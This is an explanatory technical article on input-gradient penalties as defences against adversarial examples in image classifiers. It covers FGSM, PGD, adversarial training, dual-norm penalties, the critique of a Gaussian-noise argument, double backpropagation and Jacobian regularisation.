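# Input-gradient penalties as a defence against adversarial examples

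## What are adversarial examples, and what does the input gradient have to do with them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the colour values of a photograph by amounts that a person would not notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Input-gradient penalties are a family of defences that add a term to the network's training objective to penalise rapid changes in the loss as the input changes.

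Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep image networks in 2013. Oddly, the same altered image often fooled several networks, even ones with different architectures or training data. Early explanations were overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Gradient penalties make most sense in light of that argument.

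Models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. Vulnerability varies widely among models that combine vision and language. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks aimed at a chosen wrong output succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger perturbation sizes, and about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

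### The loss and its two gradients

A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability for each possible label. For an image, x is a long list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. (Researchers often loosely call each of these numbers a pixel.)

The cross-entropy loss on a labelled image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. People ultimately care whether the predicted label is right or wrong, but a loss that records only this jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*,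 therefore study how much an attack raises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, and most of the field does the same.

The input gradient, written g, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the network's weights held fixed. Ordinary training differentiates the same loss with respect to the weights and uses the result to adjust them. For a CIFAR-10 image, g has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradient, can also produce g with little extra computation.

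### What counts as a small change

An attacker replaces x with x + δ. To say that the perturbation δ is small, one has to pick a norm, meaning a way of measuring its size:

- The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels.
- The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The infinity-norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

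The attacker's budget ε is the maximum size of δ in the chosen norm. Most work on images uses the infinity-norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, a single step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets a stored value of 120 end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and it lets all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move that far at once. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 defended models, uses the customary budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The notation varies. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, gives 8/255 as 0.031, and other papers write 8.

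Budgets in different norms are not comparable as bare numbers. A change of 8/255 to every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has a 2-norm of about 1.74. Bunzel's other CIFAR-10 setting is a 2-norm budget of 0.5, which, spread evenly, moves each pixel by only about 2.3/255, and Bunzel accordingly treats it as the weaker threat. (A 2-norm attacker is free to spend the whole budget on a few pixels, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other.)

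### Why tiny changes add up

A simple example illustrates the linear explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixels, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 lowers the score most by subtracting 8/255 from each pixel with a positive weight and adding 8/255 to each pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by a negligible 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but because all 3,072 changes lower it, the total drop is about 0.96.

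If every change keeps its size but its sign is chosen by a coin flip, most of the contributions to the score cancel. A sum of n terms of equal size with random signs is typically about √n times the size of one term. √3,072 is about 55, so the score typically moves up or down by about 0.017.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct label in a two-label problem, and the classifier initially gives that label a probability of 60%. The aligned change lowers the probability to about 36%, so the classifier now picks the wrong label. The random change, which a person could not distinguish from the aligned one by size, moves the probability by at most half a percentage point.

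Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, an aligned change of size ε moves the score by ε·m·n. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction has to be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case change to alter the label. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little enough. An attacker does not need full control of the direction. If the attacker can only choose within a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, a change ten times the worst-case length is enough to alter the label, and in a large image a change of that size may still be invisible.

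The expression ε·m·n suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this estimate, because networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights. The typical weight shrinks like 1/√n, so the effect of an aligned change still grows with image size, but like √n rather than n. In the example, an image seven times as wide and seven times as tall has 49 times as many pixels. If the weights stayed at 0.01, an aligned change would move the score by about 47. With weights seven times smaller, it moves the score by about 6.7, while the effect of random signs stays at 0.017.

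### From one gradient step to adversarial training

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves like one. Near x, the loss at x + δ is approximately the loss at x plus the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of δ. The input gradient thus plays the part that the weights played in the example. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

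x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, backpropagates to the pixels to get the gradient g, keeps only the signs of its entries, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A final step clips the pixel values to their valid range, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). For a linear classifier, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss more. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error of a logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples.

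Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps because one large step follows a curved loss surface poorly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget ε around the image and compute the input gradient there. They move every pixel a small distance in the direction of the gradient's sign, then bring any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. They repeat this with a fresh gradient each time. For CIFAR-10, their training attack used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

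Such a climb may not reach the highest loss within the budget. To see how much that matters, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The endpoints were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist.

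Mądry and colleagues treat attack and defence as two halves of one min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change to an image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that attack. Adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch, it attacks the images using the current network, then makes an ordinary weight update on the attacked images instead of the originals.

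Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a digit network with FGSM as the attack and equal weight on clean and attacked images. This cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and those still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. We would expect this from the coin-flip arithmetic, since random noise hardly ever produces a difficult input. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at larger budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to the narrow set that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD instead.

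### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Both have to be stated, because the figure depends on them. A white-box attack computes its gradients on the defended network itself. A transferred attack computes them on some other network and applies the resulting images to the defended one, in the hope that both make the same mistakes. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD shows how far apart the results can be at 8/255:

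| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The defended network | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended network | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended network | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

A white-box attacker can break about half of the images that the network otherwise gets right, although the attack looks almost harmless in the last row. Any accuracy measured under attack is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find harmful changes that the first one missed. For this reason, recent comparisons rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. Under AutoAttack, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% accuracy at 8/255. It is still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary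 classifier, at 93.6% against 99.5%.

### The plan of the defence

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs seven extra gradient computations on every batch. If the loss near an image is close to linear, g already determines the worst change, so training doesn't need to search for it. Under an infinity-norm budget, the loss can rise by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. For a budget in another norm, that sum is replaced by the dual norm of g, which is a different measure of the gradient's size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in experiments that the average size of this gradient closely tracks how vulnerable a network is.

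The defence penalises the size of g during training to make the loss flat around each training input. But the penalty acts on the slope at the input itself, and a loss that is flat there may still climb steeply within the budget. Attacks that follow the gradient can then fail even though adversarial examples remain close by, which is called gradient masking.

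## How does one derivation produce a whole family of penalties?

The min-max problem behind adversarial training has no exact solution for a neural network, and Mądry and colleagues deal with this by running an attack. Two years earlier, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) had taken a different approach in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. They thought that training on FGSM examples was promising but lacked a mathematical motivation, which they set out to supply. They replaced the loss with its linear approximation around each training input, solved for the best attack on that approximation, and put the answer back into the training objective. The result is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient g.

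The solution holds for a budget in any p-norm, so each choice of p gives a different penalty. The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the norm equals that value. This limit is called the infinity-norm.

### The best attack on a linear loss

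Lyu and colleagues started from the same min-max problem, with the attacker's budget measured in a p-norm, so that ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. To make the inner maximisation solvable, they used the linear approximation behind FGSM, which is the first-order Taylor expansion of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of δ. The attacker cannot change L(x), so all that remains is to make g·δ as large as the budget allows.

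Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, gives the ceiling:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The proof shows where the condition 1/p + 1/q = 1 comes from. We rescale δ and g so that ‖δ‖_p = ‖g‖_q = 1. For any non-negative a and b, ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q. We apply this to every pixel, with a and b as the absolute values of the entries of δ and g, and add up the results. The right-hand side sums to 1/p + 1/q = 1. Undoing the rescaling gives the inequality.

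The attacker can reach this ceiling. It takes a change whose signs match those of g and for which a^p = b^q at every pixel, which means

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1))

Lyu and colleagues obtained the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Substituting it into g·δ gives exactly ε‖g‖_q, so the training problem becomes

minimise over θ: L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) defines the dual norm of a vector more generally as the largest inner product it can have with any vector whose original norm is at most 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this definition to state the result for every norm: to first order, an attack with budget ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of g.

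The budget thus determines both the type of penalty and its weight. In the notation L + λ‖g‖_q, the derivation says that λ should equal ε. (Lyu and colleagues still chose ε by validation error, from 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.)

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) still uses this argument for linear models. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) extends the first-order expansion to an attacker whose budget applies to the whole data distribution, so some images can move further than others.

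### Three budgets, three penalties

Suppose an input has three pixels, the gradient is g = (3, −4, 0), and the budget is 0.1. The best attack and the resulting penalty depend on the norm:

| Budget in the | Best change δ | Norm of g in the penalty | First-order rise in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| infinity-norm | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 1-norm: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| 2-norm | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 2-norm: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
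| 1-norm | (0, −0.1, 0) | infinity-norm: 4 | 0.4 |

Other values of p fall in between. For p = 3, the dual exponent is q = 1.5 and the loss rises by about 0.56.

With an infinity-norm budget, the exponent 1/(p−1) shrinks to zero, so only the sign of each gradient entry affects the perturbation. The formula becomes δ = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM, and the penalty is ε times the 1-norm of g. Lyu and colleagues found this penalty unnatural because it treats directions unequally. The gradients (5, 0, 0) and (3, −4, 0) have the same length, but their penalties at ε = 0.1 are 0.5 and 0.7. They suspected that this could hurt performance, especially on data preprocessed to look roughly Gaussian. That may be a fair concern for accuracy on clean images. But the 1-norm is the right measure against an attacker with a separate budget for each pixel, because such an attacker can do more damage with the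 second gradient.

With a 2-norm budget, the best change points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖_2, and the penalty is ε times the gradient's 2-norm. Lyu and colleagues called this standard gradient regularisation and used it in most of their experiments.

With a 1-norm budget, the exponent grows without limit as p approaches 1, which drives every ratio below 1 to zero. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest slope, up or down. The formula printed in the paper omits the sign and the absolute value, so taken literally it would raise the first pixel in the example, because 3 is the largest entry, and gain only 0.3. Lyu and colleagues did not like this case either, because the penalty depends only on the largest entry of g in absolute value. The attack can still work, however. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived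 the same three attacks in parallel and found handwritten digits that a network misclassified after a change to a single pixel.

Infinity-norm attacks do the most damage in the table because a budget of 0.1 allows them more changes. Any change with a 1-norm of at most 0.1 also has a 2-norm of at most 0.1, and any change with a 2-norm of at most 0.1 has an infinity-norm of at most 0.1. To make the budgets comparable, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying the infinity-norm budget by d^(1/p) to get the p-norm budget, where d is the number of pixels. A change of equal size in every pixel that just fits one budget then just fits the others. In the example, the budgets for the infinity-norm, 2-norm and 1-norm become 0.1, 0.173 and 0.3, and the loss rises by 0.7, 0.87 and 1.2, which reverses the order in the table. If all entries of g had the same size, the three attacks would do equal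 damage under these budgets, so the choice of norm matters to the extent that the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels.

### How good is the approximation for a linear model?

Linear regression is a useful check because the exact answer is available. Lyu and colleagues warned that the exact problem is non-trivial even here, since the attacker has to maximise a convex function. For a model with a single output, however, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) gives a simple closed form. Write β for the weights and r for the residual, the target minus the prediction. A change δ can shift the residual by at most ε‖β‖_q, again by Hölder's inequality, and the attacker pushes it away from zero. The worst squared error is therefore

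(|r| + ε‖β‖_q)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖β‖_q + ε²‖β‖_q²

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss. The second is exactly the gradient penalty, because the input gradient of r² is −2rβ. The first-order approximation leaves out the third term. With β = (3, −4, 0), a residual of 1 and an infinity-norm budget of 0.1, the exact worst loss is 1.7² = 2.89, while the approximation gives 2.4.

The missing term also affects how hard the training problem is. Lyu and colleagues noted that adding the penalty makes the objective non-convex in the weights, which can indeed happen. But the full expression is convex, so the extra difficulty comes from the approximation. (Lyu and colleagues wrote the problem with a matrix of weights, which allows several outputs. One change usually cannot push every output's error as far as possible, and then the closed form no longer applies.)

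In classification, a penalty on the input gradient depends on how well the model predicts the correct label, as well as on its weights. In logistic regression with two labels, the input gradient has size (1 − P) times the size of the weight vector w, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Raising P from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same weights makes the gradient penalty ten times smaller but doesn't change a conventional penalty on the 1-norm of w.

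Goodfellow and colleagues had observed the same thing about training on FGSM examples. For logistic regression, this training subtracts ε‖w‖_1 from the correct label's score before computing the loss, and once the model is confident enough, the subtraction barely raises the loss. Their Maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, trained well on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) with FGSM at ε = 0.25. But a 1-norm penalty on the first layer's weights was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on its own training set.

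In a deep network, g is the product of the prediction error (the predicted probabilities minus the true label) and the matrix that describes how the class scores change with each pixel. Lyu and colleagues used this to explain what their perturbations look like. They computed 2-norm perturbations for a digit network and magnified them tenfold. The magnified changes erased the bottom right corner of a 2 so that it looked like a 7, extended a 3 into an 8, and turned a 6 into something like a 5. They argued that when the network is uncertain between two digits, the perturbation removes strokes of the correct digit and adds strokes of the other.

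They also say the 0, 1 and 9 stay clear because the prediction errors on those images are small. This part of the explanation does not fit their formula, which divides by ‖g‖_2 and so gives every perturbation the same length, even when a confident prediction makes the penalty small.

### Is the 2-norm penalty a form of Gaussian noise?

Adding random noise to training inputs is much older than adversarial training, and Lyu and colleagues argued that their 2-norm penalty approximately includes its effect. Their argument concerns the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the linear change in the loss averages to zero, and the expected loss rises by about s²/2 times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) contains this calculation.

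The argument has four steps:

1. Extend the Taylor expansion to second order, which adds ½·δᵀHδ to the first-order loss L + ε‖g‖_2.
2. Replace H by its Gauss–Newton approximation, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the output probabilities and ignores the curvature of those probabilities as functions of the pixels.
3. For cross-entropy, this approximation is exactly ggᵀ, the matrix whose entries are the products g_i·g_j. With δ pointing along g, the extra term becomes (ε²/2)·‖g‖_2².
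4. Since ‖g‖_2² is the trace of ggᵀ, put H back in place of ggᵀ. The extra term is now ε²/2 times the trace of H, which is the noise formula.

The algebra in step 3 is correct, but swapping ggᵀ for H is not justified. The loss is −log P, and differentiating it twice gives

H = ggᵀ − (1/P)·∇²P

where ∇²P is the matrix of second derivatives of P with respect to the pixels. The argument drops the last term, which is often much the larger of the two.

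A logistic output is enough to show this. Let z be the score of the correct label, so that P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first derivative of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − P), and the second is P(1 − P).

| Probability of the correct label | Squared slope | Second derivative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

At P = 0.9, the dropped term accounts for 0.08 of the 0.09. The ratio between the last two columns is P/(1 − P), so the substitution gets worse as the network improves.

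This substantially changes the predicted damage. If an attack lowers the score by 1, starting from P = 0.9, the loss rises by 0.159. The first-order estimate is 0.100. Adding half the squared slope to that estimate gives only 0.105, while adding half the true second derivative gives 0.145.

The two quantities agree on average if the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. At P = 0.9, the model produces the correct label nine times in ten, with a squared slope of 0.01, and the other label one time in ten, with a squared slope of 0.81. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is the second derivative. But training uses the dataset's labels, and a well-trained network gives nearly all of them a high probability.

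Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, criticised the same substitution in methods that use gradients with respect to the weights, and their algebra also applies to gradients with respect to pixels. A Gauss–Newton approximation is normally good when the model fits the data, because the part it neglects is multiplied by an error that goes to zero. Here the multiplier is instead 1/P, which never falls below 1.

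The Maxout networks in the experiments raise an even more direct objection to replacing the Hessian with ggᵀ. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives the exact input Hessian for networks built from piecewise linear units, such as Maxout or ReLU. This Hessian depends on the predicted probabilities and on how the class scores respond to the pixels, but not on the true label. The gradient does depend on the label, so ggᵀ cannot equal the Hessian in general. The paper also proves that when there are many classes and the network is very confident, the Hessian acts almost entirely along the direction of g, which partly helps Lyu's case. The substitution then gets the direction of the curvature about right, but still greatly underestimates its size.

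Work on training with noise points to the larger value. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995), the second-derivative terms vanish only after averaging over the targets, and the remaining penalty for a logistic output of 0.9 is proportional to 0.09. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) likewise obtained a weight of P(1 − P). *Invariant backpropagation* identifies the one case where the equality that Lyu and colleagues needed holds. The probability has to be a linear function of the pixels, so that ∇²P is zero, which is impossible with a softmax or logistic output.

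The argument also equates an attack of total length ε with noise that has a standard deviation of ε in every pixel, although such noise has a typical length of 28ε on a 784-pixel image of a digit.

None of this affects the first-order penalty, which does not depend on the noise argument. But it does mean the penalty provides much less information about curvature than Lyu and colleagues believed.

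### What the experiments measured

Lyu and colleagues trained on perturbed images, as in adversarial training, and used the formula to compute the perturbation rather than differentiating the penalty. This roughly doubled the training time. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) describes the procedure as a heuristic for the penalised objective, which does not establish that the procedure minimises that objective.

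They mainly reported the error on clean test images. All the networks below also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training:

| Network and dataset | No perturbation | Infinity-norm perturbation | 2-norm perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxout, MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| Convolutional Maxout, MNIST | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Small convolutional Maxout, CIFAR-10 | 12.93% | – | 12.28% |

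The 0.84% comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, and the figures without perturbation are also from earlier papers. For MNIST, the 2-norm budget was 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, Lyu and colleagues raised it to about 2, in proportion to the square root of the number of pixel values. An older kind of network with smooth sigmoid units, trained with the 2-norm perturbation but without dropout, reached 0.93% on MNIST, matching the plain Maxout network.

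The improvement over ordinary training is consistent, but on MNIST it is small in absolute terms. On the 10,000 test images, the convolutional network went from 45 mistakes to 39. The evidence for a difference between norms is weaker. Lyu and colleagues wrote that the 2-norm version consistently beat FGSM, but on the convolutional network the gap is two images. On the other MNIST task, Goodfellow and colleagues had already brought the FGSM error down to an average of 0.782% over five runs, using a larger network and a better rule for when to stop training. The two methods therefore performed about equally on that task, although the networks were not the same size.

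The robustness tests used random noise. Lyu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images and measured the error again:

| Network and dataset | Training | No noise | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxout, MNIST | Ordinary | 0.94% | 1.14% | 2.42% |
| Maxout, MNIST | 2-norm perturbation | 0.78% | 0.83% | 1.29% |
| Convolutional Maxout, MNIST | Ordinary | 0.45% | 0.76% | 20.17% |
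| Convolutional Maxout, MNIST | 2-norm perturbation | 0.39% | 0.44% | 14.36% |
| Convolutional Maxout, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 13.08% | 13.37% | 16.88% |
| Convolutional Maxout, CIFAR-10 | 2-norm perturbation | 12.28% | 12.81% | 16.80% |

On MNIST the benefit grows with the noise. On CIFAR-10 it has all but disappeared at the highest noise level.

Lyu and colleagues did not report accuracy under any adversarial attack, so their paper contains no direct evidence that the defence works against an adversary. They justified testing with noise by citing theoretical work that relates robustness to noise to adversarial robustness. But another of their experiments shows that a classifier can tolerate noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial changes of similar size. For a simple softmax classifier on MNIST, the smallest change along the gradient that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one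 had an average length of 0.27. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 0.28 on a 784-pixel image, but it raised the classifier's error rate by only 0.07 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues took this as a sign that worries about adversarial examples were somewhat overcautious, since harmful changes rarely occur by chance. Their reasoning applies to accidental changes, but not to an attacker, who chooses changes deliberately.

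Shaham and colleagues used all three kinds of budget to generate 1,203 adversarial digits that an ordinary network got wrong, then retrained the network on perturbed inputs with one kind of budget at a time. The network retrained with 1-norm perturbations classified 33.83% of the adversarial digits correctly, compared with 76.55% for the 2-norm and 79.96% for the infinity-norm. On 1,712 altered CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 56.31%, 59.92% and 65.01% respectively. Accuracy on clean images also rose slightly in every case.

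The 1-norm's poor result on MNIST fits Lyu's criticism that it acts on only one pixel at a time, although Shaham and colleagues did not test each network separately on each kind of attack. The attacks were also transferred, which makes them easier to resist. When Shaham and colleagues ran FGSM directly on the retrained networks, all three still resisted it clearly better than the original, but FGSM relies on the same linear approximation as the training.

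## Which methods belong to the family, and what does each one penalise?

Lyu and colleagues penalised the gradient of the loss at each clean training image. Other researchers arrived at similar penalties in different ways, two of them long before adversarial examples in deep networks became a concern. The penalties differ in which function the researchers differentiate, which norm they apply to the derivative, whether they square that norm, and whether they evaluate the derivative at the clean input or at a perturbed one.

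Several members of the family differentiate class scores instead of the loss. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns one score per class, called a logit, into probabilities. With K classes and d pixels, the derivatives of the logits form a K × d matrix, the Jacobian J, in which each row is the gradient of one logit. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

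| Method | Function differentiated | Norm | Squared? | Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linearised worst case (previous section) | Loss | Dual of the attacker's norm | No | Clean |
| Double backpropagation | Loss | 2-norm | Yes | Clean |
| Small random noise | Network outputs | Frobenius | Yes | Clean, standing in for noisy |
| Jacobian penalty | Logits | Frobenius | Square root over the whole batch | Clean |
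| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | Differences between logits | 2-norm | Yes | Clean |
| Wasserstein worst case | Loss | Dual of the attacker's norm | Depends on how images share the budget | Clean |
| Virtual adversarial training | Divergence between two predictions | 2-norm budget | In effect | Perturbed |
| Layerwise contractive penalty | Each layer, with respect to the layer before | Frobenius | No, as printed | Clean |

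### Double backpropagation

The oldest method in the family, double backpropagation, was meant to help character recognisers generalise to new characters. *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1991) adds a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual training objective, which limits how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The method is called double backpropagation because it needs two backward passes. The first produces the input gradient g, and since g depends on the weights, the weight update needs a second pass through the calculation of g.

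Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, took up the method as a defence and wrote the objective as

L(x) + λ‖g‖₂²

with cross-entropy as the loss. Drucker and Le Cun had used a quadratic loss, and Ross and Doshi-Velez call the two versions almost equivalent. That seems too generous when the network is confidently wrong. Take a logistic output that gives the correct label a probability of 0.01. The cross-entropy loss changes with the score at a rate of 0.99, while the squared error ½(1 − P)² changes at a rate of only 0.0098, because the output has saturated. A penalty on the quadratic loss would almost ignore this image.

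### Noise as a penalty

The previous section used Bishop's 1995 result to check a claim about curvature. The result also gives a penalty in its own right. Suppose a network has a single output f, the target is t, and every pixel receives independent noise with standard deviation s. If we expand the squared error ½(f − t)² to second order and average over the noise, the error rises by

(s²/2) · [ ‖∇f‖₂² + (f − t) · tr(∇²f) ]

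where tr(∇²f) is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each pixel. (The formula in the paper has a stray factor of ½ on the last term, which turns out not to matter.)

The last term has no lower bound, so this expression is dangerous to minimise directly. But a network that minimises squared error outputs the average target for each input, so f − t averages to zero, up to a correction of order s², even if individual errors are large. Bishop therefore dropped the term and kept s²/2 times the squared gradient. With several outputs, the squared gradient becomes the squared Frobenius norm of the output Jacobian. The two objectives have the same minimum for small noise but can differ elsewhere.

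For cross-entropy with a logistic output, the squared gradient of the score is weighted by P(1 − P), as in the previous section. As the network becomes confident, this weight falls roughly in proportion to the remaining error, while in double backpropagation it falls with the square of that error.

### From the loss to the logits

As the previous section noted, g combines the prediction error with the sensitivity of the class scores. The cross-entropy loss is −z_c + log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of class k and c is the correct class. Its derivatives with respect to the logits form the error vector e, the predicted probabilities minus the label, and the chain rule gives

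g = Jᵀe

Suppose there are two classes and two pixels, and J = 2I, so that each logit is twice one pixel. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the prediction error is e = (−0.1, 0.1) and the loss gradient is g = (−0.2, 0.2). The loss gradient has a 2-norm of 0.28, while the Jacobian has a Frobenius norm of 2.83. By these norms, the logits are ten times as sensitive to the pixels as the loss is, because the loss gradient is the Jacobian multiplied by the small prediction error.

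Since ‖g‖₂ is at most ‖J‖_F · ‖e‖₂, and ‖e‖₂ never exceeds √2, a small Jacobian guarantees a small loss gradient. The reverse does not hold. There are two simple ways to raise the probability in this example to 0.99, and they have very different effects on robustness:

| Network | Probability of correct label | Norm of g | Norm of J | Distance to the decision boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
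| Original | 0.90 | 0.28 | 2.83 | 0.78 |
| Constant added to the correct logit | 0.99 | 0.028 | 2.83 | 1.62 |
| Both logits multiplied by 2.09 | 0.99 | 0.059 | 5.92 | 0.78 |

Adding a constant shrinks the loss gradient tenfold but only roughly doubles the distance from this image to the boundary. Multiplying the logits shrinks the loss gradient almost fivefold without moving the boundary. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore rewards a network for becoming confident, whether or not the boundary moves further from the image.

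Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider the same property an advantage. They write the squared loss gradient as a sum over pairs of classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so that only classes with a non-negligible probability contribute much. In their view, this fits the idea that only points near the boundary need regularising. That is reasonable if confident images are far from the boundary, as in the middle row, but in the bottom row a vulnerable image goes unpenalised.

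Ross and Doshi-Velez also considered a variant they call certainty sensitivity, which replaces the true label with equal probabilities for all classes. In the original network above, the error vector becomes (0.4, −0.4) and the gradient norm rises to 1.13, so a confident prediction no longer makes the penalty small when the logits are sensitive to the input. But the penalty is zero when the network is split evenly between the two classes, even though the image then lies exactly on the boundary.

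Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, avoid the error vector by penalising the Frobenius norm of J itself. They train a network normally and then continue training with the penalty, so the method also works on existing networks. Their justification is a bound. To first order, the 2-norm of the smallest change that fools the network is at least

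(smallest gap between the correct logit and another logit) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

The √2 appears because the norm of the difference between two rows of J is at most √2 times the norm of J. In the original network the gap is 2.20, so the bound is 0.55, compared with a true distance of 0.78. Multiplying the logits by 2.09 scales the gap and the Jacobian equally, so the bound doesn't change. The Jacobian norm alone is therefore no better than the loss gradient as a measure of distance. Jakubovitz and Giryes rely on the cross-entropy loss to keep the gap wide while the penalty reduces the Jacobian norm in the denominator.

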